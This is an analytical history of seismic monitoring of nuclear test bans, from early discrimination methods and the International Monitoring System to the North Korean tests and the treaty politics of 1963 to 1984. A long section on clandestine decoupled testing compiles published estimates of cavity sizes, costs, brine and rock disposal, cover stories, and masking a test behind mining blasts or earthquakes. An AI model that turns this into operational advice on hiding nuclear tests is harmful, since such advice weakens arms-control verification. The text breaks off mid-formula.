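These gains would not have been enough if analysts had still had to rely on the direction of the first jolt. In an earthquake, each moving block pushes the rock ahead of it and pulls the rock behind it, so some stations record a downward jolt, and one reliable reading of this kind was enough to rule out an explosion.

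The first swing of a P-wave is often smaller than the ones that follow. In a weak event, it disappears into the noise, and the analyst may take the next swing, which goes the other way, for the start of the wave. An explosion could then show a false downward jolt and be mistaken for an earthquake. The opposite error happened when the downward jolts of a real earthquake went to places without a good station, such as an ocean, and the earthquake stayed on the list for inspection.

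Seismologists noticed in the early 1960s that explosions produced some kinds of wave only weakly. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had studied quarry blasts, pointed out that nuclear explosion records often showed a strong P-wave and no S-wave. This "lonesome P" was an unreliable sign of an explosion, because many explosion records did contain S-waves. Surface waves were a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes.

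An explosion generally produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with a P-wave of the same size, partly because it lacks the earthquake's sideways slip. Its source is also smaller and acts for less time. An earthquake strong enough for distant stations to record typically breaks a fault hundreds of metres to several kilometres long, and the slip takes time to spread along it. A small, brief source puts relatively little energy into waves as slow as surface waves.

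Analysts check whether an event's surface-wave magnitude (Ms) is as large as an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb) would produce. This works better than relying on the first jolt because it uses the largest swings on the record and analysts can average a magnitude over many stations.

The method worked especially well on Longshot, the 1965 explosion in Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Seismologists would have expected an earthquake with the same mb to have an Ms of about 6.1, but they measured 3.9. The gap of 2.2 units means that Longshot's surface waves were about 160 times smaller than an earthquake's would have been, a difference far too large to be measurement error. The average gap between earthquakes and explosions in Nevada was only 0.8 units, so the method leaves much less room for error there. Seismologists also used it to correctly identify two events in southern Algeria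 as nuclear explosions.

In June 1963 James Brune and others published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from explosions with short-period waves of the same size. Harriman's talks in Moscow opened six weeks later, so the finding came too late to affect them. The Aleutian and Algerian results appeared in 1966 and 1967.

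### Did seismology reach the goal of 1963?

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the level that the United States wanted in 1963. They cite a study of events of mb 4.5 and above, in which Lynn Sykes and others could identify 90 per cent as earthquakes simply because the events were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea. Comparing Ms with mb identified the rest.

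Whether this met the American goal depends on which goal is meant. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The standard network could routinely identify events above 4.5, which was enough for that threshold, although Richards and Zavales say that it would have needed more stations to improve detection in Europe and Asia. But in March 1962 the Americans dropped the threshold and asked for a complete ban. Elsewhere, Richards and Zavales give the desired capability as mb 4. The network fell half a unit short of that, which means it needed signals about three times as strong as those from an mb 4 event.

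In kilotons, the result is better than the American negotiators could have expected. An mb of 4.5 corresponds to a tamped explosion of about 1.2 kt by the formula for Balapan, and to about 5 kt in the wet tuff of Nevada. The Americans had thought a magnitude limit of 4.75 would leave tests of up to 20 kt uncovered.

The claim also has to allow for decoupling, because a 10 kt test in a large salt cavity would have a magnitude of about 3.7, well below what the standard stations could identify. The conclusion is retrospective too, since an official in 1969 could not have read most of this evidence. The study by Sykes and others dates from 1983, and the Nevada results that extended the method below mb 4 date from 1971 and came out several years later.

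In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published an assessment by seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers. According to Console's *The GSE Story* (2025), it found that stations could easily detect tests of 10 kt or more anywhere, and tests of 1 to 10 kt in most regions. Tests below 1 kt were difficult to detect, especially if the tester used decoupling. The assessment envisaged 50 to 100 good stations, far fewer than the 170 posts of the Geneva system. These findings were about detection, and identifying an event as a nuclear test usually requires a stronger signal.

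The networks of the late 1960s could therefore have verified compliance with the partial ban that the United States had offered in 1960. By then nobody was offering it, and the 1963 treaty had left underground testing legal. The standard changed before anyone met it, but it is hard to describe this as the Americans unfairly raising the standard, because they had asked for a wider ban while offering to accept fewer inspections.

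### Trial networks

After scientists from many countries met in Geneva in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify an international monitoring system, including its stations, communications and data centres.

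The Soviet Union was absent from the first session but joined within a year. One of the Soviet members was evidently Ivan Pasechnik, who had criticized the American seismographs in Geneva in 1959. Console, the Italian member, lists an "I. Passetchnik" in the group's photograph of March 1978. The group had a narrower assignment than the experts of 1958, because it had to design a network but didn't have to say whether the network would be good enough for a treaty.

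They divided the data into two levels. At Level I, each station would report a few measurements for every signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. At Level II, it would send the full recording, but only for events that someone asked about. In the late 1970s, analysts read the measurements off the seismograms by eye and sent them by telex at about 80 bits per second, which was too slow for sending full recordings of every event.

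The group then tested its design in three worldwide trials. In 1984 the participants mainly exchanged Level I data. In 1991 they added recordings, about 3 megabytes a day, and analysed them at up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The third trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000, with more than 50 countries taking part and a single prototype centre in Arlington. The centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. Only about 20 earthquakes a day worldwide reach magnitude 4, so the network was regularly locating much smaller events.

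This test began while diplomats were still writing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Geneva experts of 1958 had designed their network from data on one explosion, but the negotiators of 1995 and 1996 could watch a prototype operate.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Access to Soviet territory had meanwhile become easier. In 1963 the Soviet Union would accept no more than three unmanned stations. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and that July American seismologists began recording at sites around Semipalatinsk. The Soviet government had paused testing. When it resumed in 1987, it had the instruments switched off during its tests, so the stations did not directly measure nuclear explosions.

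The seismologists obtained data on how well the region's rocks carry seismic waves, and proof that a Soviet government would let Americans operate instruments near its most sensitive test site. Stations this close can also detect the high-frequency waves, which decoupling weakens least.

High-frequency data also gave analysts a new way to identify explosions, based on the difference Leet had noticed. At short range, an explosion's P-waves are strong compared with its S-waves, and the contrast becomes clearer at higher frequencies. The National Academies said in 2012 that access to such data had made it at least ten times easier to tell explosions from earthquakes. They put the number of problem events at fewer than about one a year, few enough for on-site inspections to handle. In 1962 the Americans had expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union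 alone.

### The International Monitoring System

The 1996 treaty created the International Monitoring System (IMS), which the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs and has been building ever since. The plan for the IMS includes 170 seismic stations, which is coincidentally the number of control posts in the Geneva system. Fifty of the IMS stations are primary stations, which send data to Vienna continuously. The other 120 are auxiliary stations, which record continuously but send data only when analysts request it, usually to learn more about an event that the primary stations have detected.

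The planned network is nearly complete. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 45 primary and 110 auxiliary stations as certified at the end of 2025. Work had not started on three stations of each kind. Older equipment is wearing out, and member states froze the organisation's budget for 2026 and 2027 before adjusting for inflation.

Richards and Zavales expected the 50 primary stations alone to perform significantly better than experts in 1960 had predicted for all 170 Geneva posts. They estimated that the IMS can detect and locate events in Eurasia and North America down to about magnitude 3.25. Arrays account for much of the gain. *Seismic noise suppression* (2026) reports 26 IMS arrays in Eurasia, five in North America, two in Australia and one in Africa, so the network is most sensitive where the Cold War dispute was fiercest and less sensitive in much of the southern hemisphere.

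Such thresholds are mostly calculated. For each place, a computer works out the smallest event that would have a 90 per cent chance of being detected by at least three primary stations. *Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability* (2025) notes that the CTBTO had so far relied on theoretical methods, and proposes checking the results against the signals that stations have reported.

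The threshold also changes with time. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that estimates the threshold every ten seconds. After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen in March 2025, the threshold rose significantly for about half an hour at four former test sites. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka that July reduced the network's sensitivity for several hours. These episodes give some basis to an idea from 1958, when American seismologists suggested that a country could hide a test behind a large earthquake. But the country would have to keep a device ready underground for an earthquake it couldn't predict, and other governments could use the tool to estimate how large an explosion the earthquake could have hidden.

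Signals that the stations record may never appear in the CTBTO's bulletin. Software flags a possible signal when the ground motion over a short period rises far enough above its longer-term average. It then looks for one place and time that would explain the signals at several stations, and analysts review the results. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, studied more than 5,000 bulletin events from 2003 to 2025 in a region that includes Lop Nor, China's test site, and found that the bulletin was complete there only down to about mb 4.0. Richards and Zavales give 3.25 for Eurasia.

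The two figures measure different things, since a network can detect many magnitude 3.5 events without its staff listing all of them. *Seismic noise suppression* cites limited staff as one factor that sets the practical threshold. Kitov's period also begins when the IMS had fewer stations.

Kitov recommends a method that compares new recordings with the waveform of an earlier event nearby. Because it looks for a particular shape, it can find a signal much weaker than the surrounding noise, and he says it lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. In trials it found 50 to 70 per cent more events that met the CTBTO's criteria. The earlier event must be within several kilometres of the new one for nearby stations, and within tens of kilometres for distant ones. The method therefore works best at sites with a history of tests or earthquakes, and a state trying to cheat might choose a site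 without one.

### The North Korean tests

North Korea carried out six declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the IMS detected all of them. The tests were a real trial of the network because its operators did not control the timing or size of the explosions. The first was probably smaller than 1 kt, and the CTBTO was still building the network at the time.

Estimates of test locations became more precise as the CTBTO added stations. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025), the area where a test might have taken place shrank from 800 square kilometres to about 100. Under the 200 square kilometre limit that the Soviets proposed in 1960, inspectors could not have searched all 800 square kilometres.

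Identification was harder for the smallest test. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) reports that the test's surface waves were too weak to calculate an Ms, so the comparison that had worked so well for Longshot could not be made in its usual form. For the larger tests, analysts had several kinds of evidence. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, compared P-waves with S-waves for the six explosions and six aftershocks. At frequencies above 4 cycles per second, the gap between the two groups was more than ten times the typical scatter within them, so mistaking an explosion for an aftershock, or the reverse, was very unlikely. Kitov and Rozhkov warn that this may not hold for ordinary earthquakes in the area.

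Seismology cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, since a large enough chemical blast produces much the same waves. To confirm a nuclear test, analysts look for radioactive gases such as xenon that leak from the ground. The Conversation's *North Korea tests not just a bomb* explains that stations have usually found such traces after North Korean tests, but that some underground cavities do not leak. Seismic waves were enough to locate the 2017 explosion, which had a magnitude of 6.1.

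The tests were also easy to verify because North Korea announced them, used one known site, and made no known attempt to muffle the signals. They therefore provide good evidence about tamped explosions of about a kiloton or more, but very little about decoupling. The smallest aftershocks at the site are a better guide to monitoring near the detection limit. Only the two nearest arrays, 410 and 440 km away, recorded them, and the standard threshold calculation requires three stations.

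### How small a test can the IMS catch?

In October 2025 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO 2025). On 6 February 2026 he said that it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO 2026). The October sentence had left out this limit, and the network had not become worse in the meantime.

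Eleven days later, Floyd said in another statement from CTBTO (2026) that the system could *identify* events consistent with nuclear tests down to about 500 tonnes. The change of verb matters because he also reported that the IMS had detected two much smaller events in western China in 2020 but could not establish their cause. The 500-tonne figure is therefore best read as the level down to which the CTBTO is confident about what it has seen, though stations can often detect smaller events. In April 2026, he said his organisation was "way less confident" below that level, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

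In August, Floyd (2026) told the UN General Assembly that the system's designers had aimed for 1,000 tons, and added that "500 tons is not zero tons". Other sources give much lower figures, especially for places that seismologists have studied closely. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) gives 100 tons worldwide. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* quotes a National Academies estimate of 10 tons or less for Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic.

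| Area | Stated limit | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 500 tons (Floyd, 2026) | Confident detection and identification |
| Worldwide | 100 tons (*Machine learning inference*, 2026) | Detection |
| Eurasia and North America | magnitude 3.25 (Richards and Zavales, about 2000) | Detection and location |
| Region including Lop Nor | magnitude 4.0 (Kitov, 2026) | Complete listing in the bulletin |
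| Novaya Zemlya | 10 tons or less (National Academies) | Detection |

The CTBTO shares its more detailed regional figures only with signatory states and authorised users. The published magnitudes can be converted into yields with formulas for Balapan and Nevada tuff. Magnitude 3.25 corresponds to a tamped explosion of about 25 tons at Balapan and about 150 tons in Nevada tuff. Magnitude 4.0 corresponds to about 250 tons at Balapan. These yields are approximate because seismologists fitted both formulas to larger explosions, and neither formula was made for Lop Nor.

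The limit is much higher for a decoupled test. If the cavity muffled the signal as Sterling's did, and the decoupling factor fell as yield rose, as theory predicts, an explosion of about 3.5 kt at Balapan would have a magnitude of 3.25. Analysts would need a stronger signal to be sure it was an explosion, so a somewhat larger test might also escape identification. By RAND's rule, a 3.5 kt test would need a cavity of about 245,000 cubic metres, equal to a sphere 78 metres across.

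## Studies of whether a decoupled test could be kept secret

A state would have to dig a hole more than 75 metres across, empty it and set off that 3.5 kt test inside without anyone finding out. Seismologists can calculate how weak the signal would be, but not whether satellites, leaking gas or an engineer who talked would reveal the project. In several studies, experts have tried to judge this from maps of salt deposits, records of large caverns, the history of leaks from past tests and assumptions about what intelligence services would notice. No secret test has been confirmed that could be used to check their conclusions, which are therefore weaker evidence than the measurements from Sterling or Azgir.

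### What an evader would need

To keep a decoupled test secret, an evader must find a suitable site, obtain a large and stable cavity, dispose of the material removed from it, prevent radioactive leaks that would reveal the test, achieve a yield close to the predicted one, and keep the signal too weak for nearby stations to identify. Leith's review for the US Geological Survey, *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing* (2001), gathers evidence on most of these requirements.

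The choice of site is mainly between salt and hard rock. Salt flows slowly under pressure, which seals its cracks, and miners can dissolve it with water instead of blasting it. Leith lists thick salt as widespread in China, Russia, Iran, Iraq, France and the United States, limited in Britain and Pakistan, and very limited in India, Israel and Libya. He found no record of any in North Korea. Every country he considered has hard rock such as granite, but he knew of no country that had tried to fully decouple a nuclear explosion in it.

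Making the cavity is fairly easy in salt. By Leith's figures, a fully decoupled 5 kt test at Sterling's depth needs a cavity of about 333,000 cubic metres, and a typical cavern in the US government's oil reserve is six times as large. He estimates that washing out a cavity for 5 kt would cost about $600,000. In one oil-storage project, the total cost, including land and pipelines, was about twelve times the cost of washing out the salt.

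Salt caverns normally stay full of liquid or compressed gas, which an evader would have to remove. At Kiel in Germany, the roof of one cavern fell in when its operators pumped it out, and the cavern lost 11 per cent of its volume. But Leith found few such collapses. A Texas cavern 366 metres wide, which its owners abandoned without pressure, lost only about 4 per cent of its volume in thirty years.

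In hard rock, the same 5 kt test would need about half the volume, but digging the cavity would cost about $12 million in 1994 prices, not counting access tunnels or concealment. The main difficulty is holding up a wide roof. Engineers have built many caverns up to about 35 metres wide but few wider ones. The Olympic ice rink at Gjøvik in Norway spans 61 metres, but it lies only 25 to 50 metres down, too shallow to contain a nuclear test.

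A long, narrow cavity does not need a wide roof. Calculations published in 1991 suggested that a salt cavity four times as long as it was wide would muffle an explosion well, and the Soviet chemical tests in Kirgizia gave similar results. Leith says that experts therefore had to reconsider decoupling above 1 kt in hard rock, which the Office of Technology Assessment had rejected in 1988.

Washing out one cubic metre of salt takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water, so making a cavity for a 5 kt test would produce more than two million cubic metres of brine. The evader could pump it into the sea or into deep rock, as storage companies do. In hard rock, he would have to dispose of about 165,000 cubic metres of granite, or roughly 440,000 tonnes. An oilfield or a working mine would provide a cover story for either kind of disposal. Leith discusses concealment only briefly, although the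 chance of discovery depends heavily on it.

Past underground tests varied in how often they leaked. About half of the Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, in hard rock, released radioactive gas, as did 28 of 42 on Novaya Zemlya. At the French test site in the Pacific, where engineers buried the devices deeper relative to their yield, 121 of 140 tests showed no sign of a leak. Tests in salt contained their gas better, although Gnome vented through a seam of clay just above its tunnel. After Sterling, instruments around the site recorded only normal background radiation, though a little gas seeped up the firing cable.

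These figures don't translate directly into the odds for a secret test. Soviet engineers tolerated slow leaks, because their rule was that nothing should reach the surface for at least twenty minutes. A country testing in secret would need to contain the gas better than that, but not perfectly. Leith assumes that the monitoring network would detect a burst of a tenth of the radioactive gas from a 1 kt test within twelve hours, but might miss a smaller or slower leak. A decoupled explosion also puts less pressure on the surrounding rock, which should force less gas into its cracks. Vitaly Adushkin, who had worked on containing Soviet tests for decades, told Leith that full containment in hard rock was feasible for yields of 1 to 10 kt. Leith calls this speculative because the Soviet Union never tried it.

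The yield matters because the evader must choose the size of the cavity before the test, and he may not know how powerful a new design will be. If the explosion were much larger than expected, the cavity would be too small to muffle it fully and the signal would be stronger, as at Azgir. The explosion might also crack the rock and let gas escape.

Finally, the signal has to escape identification. Leith expects fully decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kt to have magnitudes of about 2.0 to 3.5, and he notes that the magnitude usually has to be about half a unit higher for analysts to identify an event than to detect it. In parts of the southern hemisphere, where there are fewer stations, he thinks a decoupled test of 20 kt or more might go undetected. Analysts can misidentify even a fairly strong signal. In July 2000, a standard method of telling explosions from earthquakes classed a 100-ton calibration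 explosion of magnitude 4.0 as an earthquake.

### Project Dribble's cavity

Nearly all the evidence about caverns comes from ones that companies or governments built openly for other purposes. The one practical trial was Project Dribble, the American programme that later carried out Salmon and Sterling. According to Richards and Zavales, its planners wanted six explosions, some tamped and some decoupled, but the project ran out of money after some exploratory drilling and engineering work. When it resumed in September 1962, they planned a cavity for a 100-ton shot and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun constructing the cavity.

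The United States could not start digging the cavity for its planned decoupled test within three years. Richards and Zavales presume that this shows how difficult such a test is to carry out, even for a country that isn't trying to hide it. The planned cavity was small. By Leith's figures, a 100-ton test in salt needs about 6,500 cubic metres, a sphere about 23 metres across. A state working in secret on a cavity fifty times larger would therefore seem to have little chance of succeeding.

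The trial is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Lack of money had already delayed the project once. In October 1964 the Salmon explosion left a larger cavity than the one the engineers had planned to mine, so they may no longer have needed to mine one. Some of the money probably went to Salmon too. Richards and Zavales also cite a 1963 congressional hearing, which cannot be evidence of what had happened by 1965.

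Commercial builders have worked much faster. At Huntorf in Germany, engineers washed out two salt caverns for storing compressed air, each of 150,000 cubic metres, in 14 months between 1975 and 1977. Removing the brine then took five months per cavern. Each cavern has about 23 times the volume that Dribble needed and, by Leith's figures, could decouple a test of about 2 kt. Dribble's delay therefore probably reflects the problems of a research project in the early 1960s more than any difficulty with salt. Still, the delay shows that such projects can slip by years, which would give others more time to notice a secret one.

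### What the assessments concluded

The Office of Technology Assessment considered different yields separately and found no credible way to hide a test above 10 kt from a seismic network. A state couldn't secretly build a cavity large and strong enough for such a test, and even a fully decoupled explosion of that size would have a good chance of being detected.

Experts consulted for a 1988 study believed that a state with enough determination and money could build a cavity in salt to decouple tests of between about 1 or 2 kt and 10 kt. They worried most that a state would fire a decoupled test at the same moment as a large mining blast and attribute the signal to the mine. To counter this, they wanted seismic stations throughout the Soviet Union, especially near salt deposits, along with advance notice of large chemical explosions and the option of inspecting them. With such measures, most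 thought that a good network could monitor a limit of about 5 kt, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 10 kt. Below 1 or 2 kt, a state could also use granite or loose sediment, and the experts saw no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably identify such tests with the technology of the time.

Lynn Sykes, who sat on that study's advisory panel, returned to the subject in the mid-1990s, during negotiations on the total ban. He judged that strong decoupling at a few kilotons or more was feasible only in salt domes. He worried little about cavities left by earlier nuclear explosions, because other states knew about all the large ones, which were concentrated in a few parts of Russia and Kazakhstan. He knew of no country that had drained the brine from a cavern washed out with water and then fired a nuclear device in it. He thought secret tests of a few kilotons in hard rock were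 very unlikely because of the rock's natural cracks and uneven stresses and the lack of any experience.

Leith agrees with Sykes about salt but is less reassuring about hard rock. He thinks a state could build a salt cavity large enough to decouple a test of well over 10 kt, but he expects the monitoring networks to detect such a test in most of Europe and Asia. In hard rock, he puts the limit at about 10 kt and says that building such a cavity in secret would be "a landmark achievement". Below 1 kt, he sees little to stop a careful evader. Overall, he concludes that the reach of the monitoring networks limits evasion more than geology or engineering does.

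| Assessment | Upper limit for a hidden decoupled test | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | 10 kt, or about 5 kt with stations inside the country | Building the cavity in secret, and the strength of the signal |
| Sykes, mid-1990s | A few kilotons or more only in salt domes | Lack of experience, leaks and discovery of the digging in hard rock |
| Leith, 2001 | About 10 kt | Mainly the monitoring networks, plus the width of caverns in hard rock |

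The 10 kt limit appears twice in the table for partly different reasons. In 1988 the experts doubted that a state could secretly build the cavity. Leith thought a state could do so in salt, but that the signal would reveal the test. His limit therefore depends much more on having a good network in the right place.

The assessments are also less independent than they appear in the table. Leith took his cavity sizes from the 1988 study. John Murphy, a seismologist who had served with Sykes on that study's panel, contributed to Leith's review or commented on it. An error in a shared number would therefore appear in more than one assessment. Sykes considers one such number, the 20-metre radius for fully decoupling 1 kt in granite, poorly determined and probably too small. If the true radius were 25 metres, as in salt, the evader would have to remove about twice as much rock.

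According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026, *Arms Control Today*), the National Academies' 2012 study concluded that uncertainty about how much a cavity would muffle the signal would be a difficult technical challenge for an evader. The study's range for rock, a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, amounts to an uncertainty of about 0.3 magnitude units, which could determine whether a station near its detection limit picks up the test. An evader could narrow the range by setting off small chemical explosions in the cavity beforehand, as Leith points out, but those explosions would produce signals of their own.

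### Why the chances can't simply be multiplied

A simple way to estimate the chance of keeping a decoupled test secret is to give each of the six conditions a probability and multiply them. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all six would be about 12 per cent. A supporter of a ban could then argue that even a competent cheat would fail about seven times in eight.

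That calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but in practice a single choice often affects several of them. According to Leith, deeper burial generally makes a hard-rock cavern more stable and less likely to leak, because the pressure closes the cracks. A salt dome in an oil region provides a cavity that is easy to create, good containment and an innocent explanation for the drilling rigs.

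Suppose half of the possible sites are good, with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of the six conditions, and half are poor, with a 45 per cent chance. The average for each condition is still 70 per cent, but the chance of meeting all six is about 74 per cent at a good site and less than 1 per cent at a poor one. That averages 37 per cent, about three times the 12 per cent found by multiplying the averages. A state that knows which sites are good would choose one of them, so its chance would be 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how far off the simple multiplication can be.

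Success at one step can make another step harder, in which case multiplying the chances of success at each step makes cheating look easier than it is. For example, salt regions are the obvious places for other states to put seismic stations, and a site far from any station may also be far from the mines that would explain the digging. The list of steps may also leave out ways of failing, such as a defector or an intercepted phone call.

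An evader who finds that his cavern leaks air can abandon it before the test and say that he was building gas storage, so a low chance of success doesn't mean a high chance of exposure. But a state afraid of exposure will probably want better odds of success than one that would only lose money. The Office of Technology Assessment also doubted that an evader could be confident of going undiscovered even if the test itself worked.

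### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept most of this and still oppose a ban, on the grounds that a determined government might take risks that outside experts would consider foolish. The studies mainly assess whether an evader could be confident of success, but a government that believes its survival depends on a new warhead may test without that confidence. It may also expect to withstand an accusation, since a weak signal from an oilfield is easy to explain away. Leith notes that an evader could blame exploration blasting or a natural tremor.

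Another argument is that small tests are useful. According to Liang, the 2012 study found that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and with simple low-yield fission weapons. Between 100 tons and 1 kt, a state could improve its implosion designs and prove that compact weapons work. According to Leith, tests in this range are also the easiest to hide. States with long testing experience would be best placed to hide them, because, as Sykes argued, a country that had never contained an underground explosion would find it hard to keep a decoupled test of a few kilotons secret.

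Sceptics also say that a lack of detections proves nothing, because a successful secret test would leave no record, but this is true only of very small tests. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state tested in a given year. If the network would detect nine out of ten tests of the relevant size, a year without a detection lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If it would detect only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. A lack of detections is therefore good evidence against tests well above the network's limit and very poor evidence against tests of a few tons. The evidence is stronger if the state would need a series of tests, because the network would have more chances to detect one.

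### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Some of these disagreements are factual, and experiments could narrow them. Nobody has measured how well a large, long room in granite muffles a nuclear explosion, or how much gas would leak from it. Sykes thought empty salt caverns were stable only down to somewhere between 900 and 1,300 metres, while Leith accepted about 2,000 metres in some conditions. Leith proposed a series of chemical explosions in hard-rock cavities to settle several of these questions, much as the Berkner panel had proposed trials in 1959.

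Other disagreements are about how much risk a government should accept. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that a state might carry out a few small tests that nobody identified as nuclear, and more data on granite would not tell a government whether to sign anyway. The experts' estimates in 1988 ran from 1 to 10 kt partly because they disagreed about the value of high-frequency signals, and partly because they disagreed about how confident the United States had to be. When the US Senate considered the total ban in 1999, it had little help in separating technical disagreements from disagreements about acceptable risk. The Federation of American Scientists records that only one witness spoke specifically about verification, in a closed session, and that Congress had by then abolished the Office of Technology Assessment.

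Decoupling in hard rock came back as an objection in the 1990s because of new calculations and newly published Soviet data, so sceptics were not moving the goalposts. The growing attention to tests below 1 kt is harder to judge. In 1960 Latter was discussing cavities for 100 kt, and by 2001 the yields in dispute were less than a tenth of that. Sceptics who had objected only to large hidden tests, and turned to tiny ones when large ones became implausible, would have been moving the goalposts. But the value of small tests had been part of the argument at least since Nitze's testimony in 1962.

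## How verification doubts were used in policy after 1963

The military value of testing, which Nitze had raised in 1962, took up much of the Senate's three weeks of hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Decoupling was irrelevant because the treaty left underground tests legal. Teller still opposed the treaty because the United States would lose the chance to study the effects of weapons in the atmosphere. He told the senators that if they consented, "You will have given away the future safety of this country." John Foster, who directed the Livermore laboratory, urged them to reject the treaty on technical and military grounds. Richards and Zavales report that Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, supported it only if the government pursued a vigorous programme of underground tests.

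Three of the Joint Chiefs' four safeguards kept the weapons programme going, and only one, better means of detecting violations, concerned verification. Once Kennedy agreed to the safeguards they wanted, the Chiefs formally approved the treaty without asking for more. Kennedy's promise made a complete ban harder to reach, because a president who had promised a large underground testing programme could not easily end it.

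According to Schmalberger, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1986 that the two sides could have negotiated and adequately verified a complete ban. He said the administration settled for a partial one because Kennedy thought a complete ban would never get the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate. McNamara was by then a critic of the arms race and probably understated the quarrel over inspections. But Goodby, who had worked on the talks, also recalled that the Senate limited what the negotiators could accept.

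In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the three powers said they would seek an end to all test explosions "for all time". The United States held that this created no legal duty. Both superpowers tested more often after the treaty than before it, and for ten years neither pressed seriously for a complete ban.

### The cap of 1974 and the talks of 1977 to 1980

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. Its 150 kt cap on test yields was to take effect on 31 March 1976. The cap was roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so a test above it would be easy to detect, but the test's exact yield would be hard to measure.

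A protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and give the other the yields of two explosions in each distinct area, so that seismologists could work out a separate formula for estimating yields there. But the exchange would happen only after ratification. President Ford sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976, together with a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Both governments said they would respect the cap on yields in the meantime, but the Senate did not vote on either treaty. American seismologists therefore lacked the data they needed to estimate the size of Soviet tests accurately, and their uncertainty about Soviet yields became the main argument against ratifying.

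President Carter sought a total ban instead. Talks with Britain and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva in October 1977, and the Soviet side made larger concessions than at any time since 1958. It stopped insisting on an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. Nobody can tell these apart from weapons tests, and Schmalberger notes that they could also create cavities for decoupled tests. The Soviet side also accepted in principle ten sealed seismic stations on its territory, after refusing to go above three in 1963.

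The two sides also avoided the old argument about how many inspections to allow. Either government could ask to inspect a suspicious event, and the other could refuse but would have to explain why. The Americans gave up their compulsory quota because they reasoned that a refusal would itself be a warning. Some disputes remained. For example, the Soviet Union demanded ten stations on British territory, and Britain offered one.

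Opponents in Washington had meanwhile settled on a different objection, the reliability of the warheads. In June 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, told Carter in person that they could not vouch for ageing warheads without testing them. The Joint Chiefs took a similar view. Carter, who had at first sought a permanent ban, cut the proposed length to five years and then to three, after which the United States could test again. Relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the three governments suspended the talks indefinitely in 1980.

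By then the Soviet Union had agreed to as many stations as the Americans had first asked for in 1963, and the United States no longer demanded compulsory inspections. Warhead reliability became the leading objection. This counts as moving the goalposts if one treats the United States as a single negotiator. The laboratories had been consistent, since their directors had also wanted testing to continue in 1963.

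### The Soviet yield dispute

In July 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume the talks and said that the 1974 treaty's cap needed better verification first. It also accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap. In a January 1984 report to Congress, President Reagan called the evidence ambiguous but concluded that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty in these years as stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

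The accusation depended on a conversion from magnitude to yield. American seismologists knew the yields of hundreds of Nevada explosions and almost none of the Soviet ones, so they started from Nevada. The formula for wet volcanic rock there is about m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y. It gives much larger yields than the later formula for Balapan, where the Soviet Union fired most of its largest tests in this period:

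| Magnitude (mb) | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Balapan formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | about 10 kt | 2.5 kt |
| 5.2 | about 40 kt | 10 kt |
| 6.08 | about 470 kt | 150 kt |

Anyone who applied the Nevada formula unchanged to a Soviet test exactly at the limit would therefore estimate its yield at more than three times the limit.

The difference comes mostly from the hot mantle under Nevada, where the crust is stretching. The Soviet site stands on old, stable crust over colder mantle, which absorbs much less of a P-wave. Seismologists describe the loss with a quantity called t*, the time that the wave spends in each layer divided by a number for how little that layer absorbs. A wave of frequency f arrives with its amplitude multiplied by

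e^(−π f t*)

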